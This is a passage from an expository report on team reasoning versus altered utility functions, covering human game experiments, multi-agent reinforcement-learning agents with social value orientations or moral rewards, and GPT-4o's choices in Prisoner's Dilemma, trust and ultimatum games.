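The idea of team reasoning comes from work on utilitarianism by David Hodgson (1967) and Donald Regan (1980). Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden later developed it into theories of how people play games. Gold and Sugden write out the reasoning as an argument. Applied to Rose, it has four premises:

1. Rose is a member of a group, here the pair.
2. Both members identify with the group, meaning that they think of it as a single agent with a single aim.
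3. Both want the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. One joint plan gives the group a higher payoff than any other.

Rose concludes that she should do her part in that plan. The last three premises also have to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. In Hi-Lo, the best plan is for both to choose High, so Rose chooses High. She doesn't have to predict Colin's choice first. She is confident that he will choose High because the premises imply that he is reasoning in the same way.

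A person who maximizes joint payoff values the outcomes at 4, 2 and 0, just as a team reasoner does. But she chooses her own best action given what Colin does, while the team reasoner looks for the best pair of actions. Team reasoning is therefore a decision rule and not another set of weights. In a group of one, it becomes ordinary maximizing, so Gold and Sugden regard it as rational in the usual sense, but with the group as the agent.

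Bacharach and Sugden disagreed about when people reason this way. Bacharach thought it depends on how a person happens to see the game, as the same drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. He expected Hi-Lo to make people think in terms of "we", and the Prisoner's Dilemma to do so less reliably, because a player may instead notice that the other could double-cross her.

He used ω for the probability that a player thinks as "we". In Gold and Sugden's example with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, suppose that everyone who doesn't think this way defects. If team reasoners plan to cooperate, the average payoff per player is

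4ω² − 2ω + 6.

If they plan to defect, it is 6. Team reasoners should therefore cooperate only if ω is above 1/2.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator and a defector together earn 5, while two defectors earn 2. Bacharach's team reasoner therefore cooperates even if she is sure that Colin will defect. People hardly ever do this. Bacharach's theory can explain why if learning of a defection stops them from thinking as "we". Sugden's theory doesn't need this explanation, because it assumes that people reason as a team only when they have reason to believe that the others will too.

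Sugden later also dropped the requirement that a joint plan be the best one. His newer version only requires that everyone get more from the plan than they could guarantee for themselves. Gold and Colman point out that both players choosing Low then also counts as a solution to Hi-Lo. So anyone testing team reasoning has to say in advance which version they mean.

### Do people reason as a team?

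Colman and colleagues tested team reasoning on 81 people, mostly undergraduates. Each game had a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that paid both players more. Participants received cash for one randomly chosen game in each of two experiments.

In the first experiment, participants read four short stories and chose among five ways of assigning money to themselves and an unknown partner. Each person received what she had assigned to herself plus what her partner had assigned to her. In a story about collecting for charity, the option with the highest joint payoff gave £5 to oneself and £6 to the partner, while the most selfish option gave £6 and £4. In a story about a prize draw, the first option was the same, but the most selfish one gave £6 to oneself and £2 to the partner.

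| Story | Chose highest joint payoff | Chose highest own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | 59% | 35% |
| Campaigning against a crop trial | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | 22% | 59% |

A fixed weight on the partner's payoff can't explain why more people chose the joint option in the charity story than in the prize draw. Choosing it costs Rose £1 in both, but gives her partner £2 more in the charity story and £4 more in the prize draw. She should choose it in the charity story if she values her partner's money at more than half of her own, and in the prize draw if she values it at more than a quarter. So at least as many people should have chosen it in the prize draw. Different expectations about the partner's choice can't explain the result either, because that choice adds the same amounts to all of Rose's options. The stories seem to have changed people's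 motives or their idea of what to do, although the experimenters had said that the stories were only meant to explain the payoffs.

In the second experiment, the same people played five games without stories. Each player chose C, D or E. The joint payoff was highest if both chose C, and the only equilibrium was for both to choose E. In Game 1, for example, each player got £8 if both chose C and £6 if both chose E, but a player whose partner chose C could get £9 by choosing D. The last column of the table shows the best option for a selfish player who thinks her partner is equally likely to choose any of the three.

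| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Selfish reply to a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

Most people chose C in every game, and between 76% and 88% of those who did so expected their partner to choose it too. They could have earned more by choosing something else, so they weren't maximizing their own payoffs. Colman and colleagues conclude that they were reasoning as a team.

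But changed utilities explain these choices just as well. In every game, the total payoff is highest when both players choose C, so a player who maximizes joint payoff and expects her partner to choose C will choose C herself. In Game 1, she only has to value her partner's money more than a third as much as her own. The experiment is good evidence against pure self-interest, but it can't distinguish team reasoning from concern for the partner.

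Most participants who didn't choose the joint plan seem to have chosen the best selfish reply to a random partner, shown in the last column. That reply was the second most popular choice in Games 1, 2 and 5. In Game 3, C and D tie as the best selfish reply, and 95% of people chose one of the two. In Game 4, C is both the joint plan and the best selfish reply, and 86% chose it. The results look like a mixture in which a little over half of people choose the joint plan and most of the rest reply selfishly as if their partner chose at random. Colman and colleagues suggest instead that the joint plan was more popular relative to the equilibrium in Games 1 and 4 because it was worth £4 more to the pair, compared with £2 more in the other games. That doesn't explain why so many more people chose C in Game 4 than in Game 1.

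Replying to a random guess is an example of the reasoning described by cognitive hierarchy theory, the main rival to team reasoning in research on coordination. According to this theory, some people choose without thinking about the other player, some choose the best reply to those people, and others reason one step further. In Hi-Lo, someone who expects Colin to choose at random gets 1 point on average from High and half a point from Low, so she chooses High without thinking in terms of "we".

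The theories can disagree when two people have to pick the same item from a list. Suppose the list contains three beach resorts and a mining town. Under cognitive hierarchy theory, people might choose the resort they think others would like best. Team reasoners might choose the mining town, because the rule "pick the odd one out" leads them both to the same answer.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory in two coordination experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. They also gave participants questionnaires, and concluded that how people reason depends on the context. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) used new games to test team reasoning against the simpler idea that people respond as if the other player chose at random. Gold and Colman count its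 results as support for team reasoning.

Gold and Colman also describe other ways to reach High. Rose may assume that Colin will do whatever she does, which makes High worth 2 and Low worth 1. She may choose as if he could foresee her choice and respond to it, or she may imagine what they would agree on if they could talk. Gold and Colman doubt that it is rational to assume Colin will do the same, because Rose's choice may be evidence about his but doesn't cause it. They also doubt that a merely imagined agreement gives either player a reason to keep it. But people may reason in these ways whether or not it is rational, and each way leads to the same choice as team reasoning, so we can infer little about how a player reasoned from her choice of High.

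### Can an unusual utility function imitate team reasoning?

In 2021, the philosopher Hein Duijf proved that the usual changes of payoffs can't reproduce the choices of team reasoners, but argued that a different kind of change can.

To rule out both players choosing Low, a utility function has to make Rose prefer High when Colin chooses Low. She then has to prefer an outcome in which both get nothing to one in which both get 1. Duijf proved that three broad classes of functions don't allow this:

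- **Functions concerned with equality.** These may penalize unequal payoffs, but when everyone's payoffs are equal, they favor the outcome that gives everyone more. Fehr and Schmidt's function is one of them.
- **Weighted sums of the players' payoffs, with or without a penalty for inequality.** If such a function makes High a best reply to High, it also makes Low a best reply to Low.
- **Functions concerned with kindness, such as Rabin's.** They give nobody a reason to leave an outcome that is the best for everyone unless all the players change their actions at once. Both choosing Low is an outcome of this kind.

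Duijf then proposed a function that does select High:

U = γ × (own payoff) + δ × (best group payoff still possible given one's own action).

The best result still possible for the group is 2 if Rose chooses High and 1 if she chooses Low. When Colin chooses Low, High is therefore worth 2δ to her and Low is worth γ + δ, so she chooses High if δ is larger than γ. The only equilibrium is then for both to choose High. Duijf also proved a more general result for games in which all the players belong to the team and a single joint plan is best. In these games, if γ is 0 and δ is positive, doing one's part in that plan is always the dominant choice.

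The function isn't outcome-based. If Rose and Colin choose differently, both get nothing, but Rose values the result at 2δ if she chose High and at δ if she chose Low. Duijf's explanation is that people care about which group action they took part in, even if the others didn't do their share.

The psychologist Andrew Colman, who also worked on the 2008 experiments, replied in 2022 that this proves very little. For any theory that predicts a particular set of choices, we can give every player a utility of 1 if everyone makes those choices and 0 otherwise. The players then have a reason to do what the theory predicts. These payoffs even have a simple psychological meaning, that everyone wants the predicted outcome and thinks all other outcomes equally bad. But nobody would say that the payoffs explain the theory or show that its account of people's reasoning is unnecessary.

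Colman's proof has a gap. He says that the predicted outcome is the only Nash equilibrium of the new game, but in Hi-Lo, both choosing Low is still an equilibrium. If Rose alone switches to High, she still gets 0, so she has no reason to switch. High is only weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than Low and sometimes better. We can repair the proof by giving each player a payoff of 1 for doing their own part, whatever the others do. Each part is then strictly dominant, so the predicted outcome is the only equilibrium. This strengthens Colman's point, because it shows that suitable payoffs can reproduce any set of choices exactly.

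Colman also objected that Duijf's function does not reflect a natural motive. He asked why someone who chose Low while her partner chose High would think of herself as having taken part in a plan for both to choose Low. This objection is less convincing, because in Hi-Lo Duijf's formula gives the same values as *Homo moralis* when δ = κ and γ = 1 − κ, and *Homo moralis* reflects a familiar moral question, "what if everyone did that?" The formulas differ in other games. If a player defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the *Homo moralis* formula uses what she would get if both defected, while Duijf's uses the best group result still possible given her defection, which occurs when Colin cooperates.

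Duijf's function can also predict different choices from team reasoning if both of its weights are positive and stay the same from game to game. Suppose the group payoff is the sum of the two players' payoffs and δ is three times γ. In our usual Prisoner's Dilemma, Rose cooperates with a cooperator, because cooperating is worth 21γ and defecting 20γ. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 5.9, defecting is worth 23.6γ, so she defects. A team reasoner would still cooperate, because mutual cooperation still has the highest total, so an experiment could distinguish the two. But if γ is 0, as in Duijf's general theorem, the function predicts the same choices as team reasoning, so no experiment on these choices could distinguish them.

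Colman's first remaining objection is that if the numbers in Hi-Lo already include everything the players care about, there is nothing left to transform, and changing the numbers just produces a different game. That is correct, but experimenters usually know only the money or points at stake, and they can reasonably ask how people value those. His other remaining objection is that a conclusion about what "we" should do can't be the same as one about what "I" should do. This may well be true of the reasoning, but an observer who sees only the choices can't use it to decide between the accounts. Duijf accepted that anyone who defends a real difference between the accounts has to look beyond behavior, for example at people's beliefs.

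So Duijf is right that a payoff function can match a team reasoner's choices, but as Colman rightly says, matching them is not enough to explain them. Duijf's function also takes the group's ranking of outcomes as given and searches for the best joint result, which is much of what team reasoning involves. Duijf left open whether anyone could obtain that ranking without reasoning as a group.

Decision rules can be just as flexible as changed payoffs. Duijf pointed out that any utility maximizer counts as a team reasoner with a team of one. An investigator could also list everything an agent did in an experiment and treat that list as the agent's decision rule.

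### Tests that can separate the two accounts

The choice between the accounts is an empirical question only if the utility function is simple and the investigator fixes it in advance and reuses it in new games. Suppose, for example, that Rose is a linear altruist who puts a weight of 0.8 on Colin's payoff. With our usual payoffs, she cooperates with a cooperator, and the same weight predicts that she will stop if the temptation payoff rises above 5.4. A function that gives Rose 1 for mutual cooperation in one game and 0 for everything else fits that game perfectly, but it doesn't predict what she will do in Hi-Lo or how she will divide £10.

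The decision rule must also be stated precisely. "Copy the other player's last move" makes clear predictions, but if the rule is "do the cooperative thing", an investigator can decide afterwards what counts as cooperative. Even team reasoning needs a definition of the best plan. If Rose and Colin want the highest total and the temptation payoff is 9, the best plan is for one to cooperate and the other to defect. Either player could be the one who defects, and the basic theory provides no way to choose between these two plans.

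The investigator also has to allow for mistakes. Suppose the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(U/λ), as in van Leeuwen and Alger's model, and λ is 1. If cooperating is worth 1 point more than defecting, Rose cooperates 73% of the time. If her utility function is linear and λ stays the same, tripling all the payoffs raises the advantage to 3 points, and she cooperates 95% of the time. A perfect maximizer would cooperate every time in both cases.

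The table lists six tests that an investigator could run on people or AI agents.

| Test | Maximizing a fixed function | Following a rule | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the temptation payoff past the threshold that the fitted function predicts | The agent starts to defect against cooperators | An agent that copies moves doesn't change; a team reasoner doesn't change while mutual cooperation is still the best plan | The estimated threshold may be wrong, or the rule may have an exception for large temptations |
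| Change only the labels | An outcome-based maximizer doesn't change if its expectations stay the same | Choices change if the rule refers to kinds of action, such as "be fair" | Labels can change what the agent expects others to do |
| Multiply all payoffs by the same positive number | With a linear function, an exact maximizer doesn't change and a noisy one becomes more consistent | Choices don't change if the rule ignores the size of the payoffs | Attitudes to risk or reciprocity can make the stakes matter |
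| Play Hi-Lo | With the usual positive weights, the agent chooses High only if it thinks the other's chance of doing so is at least 1/3 | A team reasoner who looks for the best plan chooses High | An agent that replies to a random guess also chooses High |
| Replace the partner with a program that gains nothing | An agent that cooperated out of concern for its partner stops | An agent that copies moves carries on; a team reasoner stops if it doesn't see the program as a teammate | The agent may act from habit, think that someone collects the program's points, or hope to influence its later moves |
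| Fit one game and predict another | The same function predicts the new choices | The same rule predicts the new choices | If the games are very similar, a separate habit for each kind of game could predict just as well |

The effects of label changes in the wording experiments are already evidence against outcome-based functions in people. Hi-Lo is the weakest test in the table because many kinds of reasoning lead to High. Games like those in Colman and colleagues' second experiment are more useful because they can distinguish a joint plan from a selfish reply to a partner assumed to choose at random.

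The tests are more informative together, because adjusting an account to fit one test often determines what it predicts in another. Suppose Rose still cooperates with a cooperator when the temptation payoff is 6.5. A linear altruist would do this only if her altruism weight were above 7/6, and she should then cooperate with known defectors too. If Rose defects against them, Fehr and Schmidt's function still fits both choices, provided her guilt weight β is above 0.54. But anyone with a β above 0.5 should split the money evenly in a dictator game, so if Rose keeps most of it, Fehr and Schmidt's function doesn't fit her choices either.

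## How are effective payoffs built into reinforcement-learning agents?

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training gradually adjusts its policy, which links what it observes to what it does, so that it collects more reward over time. A programmer writes the agent's effective payoffs, whereas researchers have to infer people's effective payoffs from their choices.

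An ordinary agent trains on its given payoff, the reward its environment gives it, such as one point for each apple it picks up. McKee and colleagues add a term to this reward that depends on how the other agents are doing, and compare the resulting training reward to Kelley and Thibaut's effective matrix.

The parallel is good but not exact. Rose consults her effective payoffs when she chooses, whereas an agent receives its reward after it has acted, and the reward affects only what it does later. So we should look at both the reward and the behavior that training on it produces.

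### Two formulas for social value orientation

Psychologists measure a person's social value orientation, but a programmer can simply set an agent's. In McKee and colleagues' 2020 method, the agent has a target angle, and at each step the program calculates the actual reward angle:

reward angle = arctan(others' mean reward / own reward).

The agent then trains on

U = own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|,

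where w sets the cost of missing the target. Suppose an agent with a 45° target gets 4 and the others average 2. The reward angle is arctan(2/4), or 26.6°, which misses the target by 18.4°. If each degree costs 0.1, the agent trains on 4 − 1.84 = 2.16.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a projection:

U = own reward × cos θ + others' mean reward × sin θ.

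At 45° the sine and cosine are both 0.707, so rewards of 4 and 2 are worth 4.24. The table compares the two formulas for a 45° agent.

| Own reward | Others' mean | Penalty | Penalty version (U) | Projection version (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.84 | 2.16 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.84 | 0.16 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 14.14 |

The projection is the two-weight formula from earlier sections, so at 45° it depends only on the total reward. The penalty depends only on the ratio between the agent's reward and the others' rewards. For a 45° agent, it is zero whether everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 10, and the agent favors the larger rewards only because it also trains on its own reward. An "altruist" with a 90° target and a reward of 0 trains on the same number whether the others get 1 each or 100 each.

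The two versions also produce different kinds of cooperators, so "45° agents" in two papers can have quite different motives. In Rose's Prisoner's Dilemma, with a penalty of 0.1 per degree, a 45° agent gets 3 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting when its partner cooperates, but 1 for defecting and −4.5 for cooperating when its partner defects. The penalty version therefore favors conditional cooperation, much like Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, while the projection version favors cooperating whatever the partner does.

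### Training agents to share apples

Researchers built inequity aversion into these agents before social value orientation. In 2018, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, added Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt terms to the reward. The original formula compares payoffs from a single play, but in a video-game world one agent may eat an apple long before another does. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

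Groups of five agents learned to play two games. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby. Agents trained on their own rewards did badly in both games. Guilt helped most in Cleanup, where two of the five agents took on most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help there, but a single envious agent was enough to help in Harvest, because it used a beam to fine agents that took too many apples.

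When Hughes and colleagues delayed the added reward, its benefit disappeared. They concluded that the reward works partly as an early warning. An agent that overharvests suffers the environmental damage much later, when it is hard to connect to the overharvesting, but a guilt penalty or a fine comes at once. So the added reward may produce cooperation by making the long-run consequences easier to learn, and we can't tell from an agent's cooperation how much it "cares" about the others.

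McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which a patch dies once an agent eats its last apple. Every agent had the same target in uniform populations, while targets varied around a mean in mixed ones. Equality is scored from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
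|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform 90° populations produced a lot but shared it unevenly. Most agents did the prosocial work, and a few specialized in collecting the apples, which someone had to do for the others' work to benefit anyone. Kelley and Thibaut had noticed the same problem in payoff matrices, where two altruists can do worse than an altruist paired with a self-interested partner.

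The 45° populations illustrate that a group of equally poor agents incurs no penalty. In HarvestPatch, these populations divided the apples almost perfectly equally but produced only a little more than selfish agents, and in Cleanup they produced practically nothing.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed result can't be compared directly with a uniform one. Uniform and mixed populations share only one mean angle, 45°, and mixing made little difference there. They also chose the value of w that worked best for altruists, which may have put the 45° agents at a disadvantage.

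In two of the successful mixed populations, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch, kept farther from other agents, and cleaned more. They also went to clean while apples were still in view. But agents tended to end up with more selfish reward angles than their targets. This isn't necessarily a failure of training, because the formula also includes reward for an agent's own apples, and enough apples can make up for missing the target.

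Agents trained with the projection version have more consistently behaved as its formula implies. McKee, Bai and Fiske used it in Coins, a game for two players of different colors. Any coin gives 1 point to the player who picks it up, but picking up a coin of the partner's color takes 2 points from the partner. For a 45° agent, such a coin is worth 0.707 × (1 − 2) = −0.71. Agents at 0° learned to pick up every coin, and their joint score was around zero, while agents at 45° learned to leave the partner's coins alone.

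In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) call the projection the "effective reward". They trained agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on three two-player games in which each player walks around collecting green (cooperative) or red (defecting) resources. When two players meet, the mix of resources each has collected determines its probability of cooperating. Agents with higher angles behaved more cooperatively, both in these games and in a five-player game about mushrooms. In the mushroom game, low-angle agents ate the kind that fed only themselves, and sometimes a kind that slightly reduced their own reward and destroyed other mushrooms.

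In one of the three games, which used exactly the payoffs in Rose's matrix, the agents learned only unconditional strategies. The earlier thresholds for a fixed weight on the partner's payoff may explain why. The threshold is two-thirds for returning cooperation and one-quarter for cooperating with a defector, equivalent to angles of 33.7° and 14.0°. Agents with angles of −15° and 0° are below both thresholds, so they do better by defecting whatever their partner does. Those with angles of 60° and 75° are above both, so they do better by always cooperating.

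Madhushani and colleagues then trained a selfish agent to do well against this mixed group. In the stag hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, purely because matching the other player gives the highest payoff in that game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected. An agent's conditional cooperation is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone has changed its payoffs.

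Other designs combine motives or let the weights change. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds a preference for fairness to the two-weight formula, as Van Lange's model did for people. In Li and colleagues' system, agents learn how much of their reward to give each other. For example, an agent might train on 60% of its own reward and 20% of each of two other agents' rewards. These shares can change during training, so there is no single stable function to attribute to the agent until they settle.

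### Changing the learning rule instead

The agents described so far can read each other's rewards, which people can't do. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed that access in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it, then estimates others' rewards by applying the same predictor to what it observes happening to them.

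Mohamed and colleagues tried using the estimates in two places. They first added them to the reward, as in the earlier work. They also tried them in the policy update, the training step that makes an action more or less likely depending on whether things went better than expected. In this second design, the agent's reward stays selfish, but its actions also get credit when things go better than expected for others. The researchers describe this as a rule for assigning credit and say that it doesn't faithfully maximize any fixed social objective. This is about as close as a learning algorithm comes to the decision-rule account, although the rule governs how the agent learns and not how it deliberates.

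Results depended on whether the social preference was built into the reward or the policy update. In the Escape Room game with five agents, three have to pull a lever and lose 1 each so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Agents trained only on their own rewards never pulled the lever. Agents with simple benevolence reached 17 when it was built into the update. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 when the aversion was built into the reward, with an added estimate of each agent's future prospects, but never opened the door when it was built into the update. Mohamed and colleagues argue that a penalty for being ahead gives an agent something to avoid, while the update version only changes whose results get the credit.

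In their version of Cleanup, benevolent agents that could see true rewards were the most productive. They collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest of the five got nothing. Agents with inequity aversion in the reward collected about 12% fewer, but shared the cleaning and the apples about equally. Their cooperation collapsed when each agent could see only its own neighborhood instead of the full map, because the estimate of future prospects led agents to react to inequalities that didn't exist.

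### Rewards that encode a rule

An agent's reward doesn't have to depend on payoffs. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents rewards based on moral theories. Their "Deontological" agent loses 5 points if it defects after its opponent cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0. Their "Utilitarian" agent gets the sum of the two players' payoffs. Other types got rewards for equal payoffs, for cooperating with anyone, or for a mixture of the two.

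The rule here is weaker than tit for tat, since it forbids defecting against a cooperator but doesn't require defecting against a defector. The agent still maximizes a reward, but that reward is calculated from the record of moves, so multiplying every payoff by a hundred would leave it unchanged. The agent therefore doesn't fit the changed-utility account as this report defines it.

Each agent kept a table with a value for cooperating and for defecting after every possible pair of previous moves. It played 10,000 rounds, starting with entirely random choices and making fewer of them over time. Tennant and colleagues repeated each pairing 100 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma (with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1), the Deontological and Utilitarian agents ended up behaving identically against every opponent that was also learning. They cooperated with each other, and selfish agents exploited both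 of them in every run.

This isn't surprising, because in all three games that Tennant and colleagues used, cooperating gives a larger combined payoff whatever the other player does. The Utilitarian agent therefore never had a reason to do anything the rule forbids. It would have had a reason if the temptation payoff were above 5, since exploiting a cooperator would then bring the pair more than the 6 points from mutual cooperation.

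The two types did behave differently against a program that always defects. An appendix to *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023) reports that the Utilitarian agent cooperated in every run, as an agent that maximizes the total payoff should. The Deontological agent defected in half of the runs. Its rule forbids defecting against a cooperator, and this opponent never cooperated, so the agent could not break the rule and received a reward of 0 for either move.

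The Deontological agent cooperated with selfish learners in every run, even though a selfish learner also ends up always defecting, at which point the agent should again be indifferent. The reward can't explain the difference, so it must come from the course of the training or from how the program breaks ties.

A rule in the reward can also depend on the partner's behavior. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), agents acting for human users get a large bonus only when both parties cooperate. The agents tended to settle into the worse of two equilibria without the bonus, and found the better one more often with it. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) found that some types of moral agent also steer selfish agents, which don't share their rules, toward cooperation.

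### Does the trained policy still track payoffs?

An agent trained on effective payoffs does not necessarily act on them. In the Coins agents, the changed reward went only to the critic, the part of the system that estimates during training how well things are going. The actor, which picks the moves, received only an image of the game. Once training stops, such an agent has no payoffs to consult and follows habits that earned a high reward in the past.

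If we raised the temptation payoff for an agent like this, its next move would stay the same, so the payoff tests in the previous section would class it as a rule-follower. In a way, that classification would be right. The agent is much like Kelley and Thibaut's person who adopts a policy for its long-run payoff and then just follows it, except that she can reconsider.

Continued learning doesn't guarantee that an agent will adjust either. By the end of their 10,000 rounds, Tennant and colleagues' agents had stopped trying random moves. If the temptation payoff then rose to 9, a Utilitarian agent that always cooperated would never find out that defecting now brings a larger total.

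The habits may not have been the best ones for the original reward. When Tennant and colleagues' agents made random moves only 5% of the time from the start, pairs of Utilitarian agents settled into each of the four possible outcomes, including mutual defection, in about a quarter of runs, because early luck had fixed their behavior. The Deontological agents learned to cooperate with each other under either schedule of random moves. In the main experiment, agents rewarded for equality exploited cooperative partners in 15–20% of runs, although cooperating would have made the payoffs more equal. When they played 50,000 rounds instead of 10,000, they always cooperated, so inferring their utilities from their behavior at round 10,000 would have given the wrong answer.

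Mohamed and colleagues found something similar when they made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. If agents see true rewards, benevolent ones should leave more apples for those who value them most, and inequity-averse ones should leave fewer for them. But under every training method, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and got about twice the return. The agents had trained with the new values from the beginning, so habits learned under the old values can't explain the result. Dividing apples according to value may be hard to learn, or settings tuned for equal values may not have suited the new game.

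Of these experiments, only the Coins studies seem to have changed the payoffs after training. To avoid showing human participants any losses, McKee and colleagues added 2 points to each player's reward for every coin collected, apparently without retraining the agents. They considered the dilemma unchanged, but the added points matter because players can also leave a coin where it is, which still earns no points. To a 45° agent, taking the partner's coin is now worth 2.12 instead of −0.71, and having the partner take it is worth 3.54. Ignoring delays, the agent should leave the coin only if the partner has at least a 60% chance of collecting it.

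An agent that still avoided every such coin when its partner was on the far side of the room would be acting from habit. Participants still rated the 45° agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, as we would expect if the agents hadn't changed their behavior. But the studies examined how people perceive agents and didn't test whether the agents' behavior had changed. Madhushani and colleagues tested trained agents in new situations, but they changed the partners and kept the payoffs the same.

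A proper test would retrain agents under new payoffs and also change the payoffs for agents that are already trained. Retraining shows what the reward function favors. With a temptation payoff of 6, for example, a Utilitarian agent should learn to exploit cooperators and a Deontological one should not. Changing the payoffs after training shows whether the agent itself responds to them, but only if it can observe the payoffs and was trained with different ones. An agent that chooses its action from a table of past moves can't observe payoffs, whereas a language model can read them in its prompt.

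## Can a utility function describe how language models treat others?

Developers train a language model to predict text and then usually adjust it so that people rate its answers more highly. Neither step gives the model the points that a later prompt mentions. When a prompt describes a game with 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating, the model can't spend the points, and winning more of them doesn't change how it behaves afterwards. So it isn't obvious what its given payoffs are.

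A person's given payoffs come partly from her own needs and tastes, and a reinforcement-learning agent's are the rewards from its environment. A language model's closest equivalent is the rating its answers received during training, which depended on whether people liked them. People may well have preferred generous answers to greedy ones, so a model that offers half its points to a stranger may be giving the kind of answer that was rewarded most in training.

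Researchers mostly set this problem aside. They treat the points that a prompt assigns to the model as its given payoffs, and look for a utility function of everyone's points that fits the model's choices. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues take this approach in *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), while saying that large language models "don't actually want anything". Their estimates describe how a model's choices vary with the numbers in its prompt, without assuming that it feels or needs anything.

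That is a reasonable way to summarize choices, and we can test it by predicting new choices. But it makes comparisons with people less direct because, unlike a model, a person who gives away $5 is $5 poorer. Cook and colleagues also warn that a model may give whatever answer seems most socially acceptable, or may recognize a famous experiment. They found references to the economics literature in the reasoning that some models write out before answering. Such a model may be giving the standard answer instead of responding as a participant would.

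### GPT-4o plays games designed for people

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 18 games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people. They tested a version from August 2024, which is now old. They ran the whole set 50 times, with each game in a new conversation, so the model couldn't remember earlier games. GPT-4o chose a move for each role and estimated what others would do. Each point was worth a hypothetical $0.50 in the prompt, and raising this to as much as $5,000 didn't change the results. Answers could be at most 20 characters long, which left no room for written reasoning.

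| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: returns cooperation | 31% | 98% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates with a defector | 6% | 2% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: expected share of others who return cooperation | 28% | 67% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% |
| Trust game: shares the proceeds | 33% | 95% |
| Ultimatum game: proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% |
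| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% |

People predicted that others would behave roughly as they did themselves, but GPT-4o predicted that others would be much less cooperative than it was. An unusually cooperative player should expect less cooperation from others than from herself, so this difference needn't be an inconsistency, as Lu and colleagues consider it.

GPT-4o's first moves are weak evidence that it gave weight to the other player's points. Given the expectations it reported, even a player who cared only about her own points would cooperate first in three of the six Prisoner's Dilemmas. Its second moves are better evidence, because a selfish second mover always defects.

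Lu and colleagues then fitted the function that van Leeuwen and Alger had fitted to people:

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Kantian concern (κ) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Noise (λ) | 7.19 | 1.77 |

Taken literally, a guilt weight of 0.61 means GPT-4o valued the other player's points more than its own whenever it was ahead. The low noise means it chose more consistently than people did. But Lu and colleagues doubt that these numbers describe its motives. They call the numbers "pseudo-true values", which make the behavior look rational if the formula is right. Because GPT-4o's choices changed so little with the payoffs, the researchers suspect it applied a fixed rule, "cooperate when possible".

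### Strong guilt can look like a rule

The following check is not Lu and colleagues' own, but it uses their payoffs and estimates. As before, T, R, P and S are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs. Against a cooperator, guilt makes defecting worth T − β(T − S), so, leaving aside the small Kantian term, the second mover should cooperate if

β > (T − R) / (T − S).

| T, R, P, S | Guilt needed | People who returned cooperation | GPT-4o |
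|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% |
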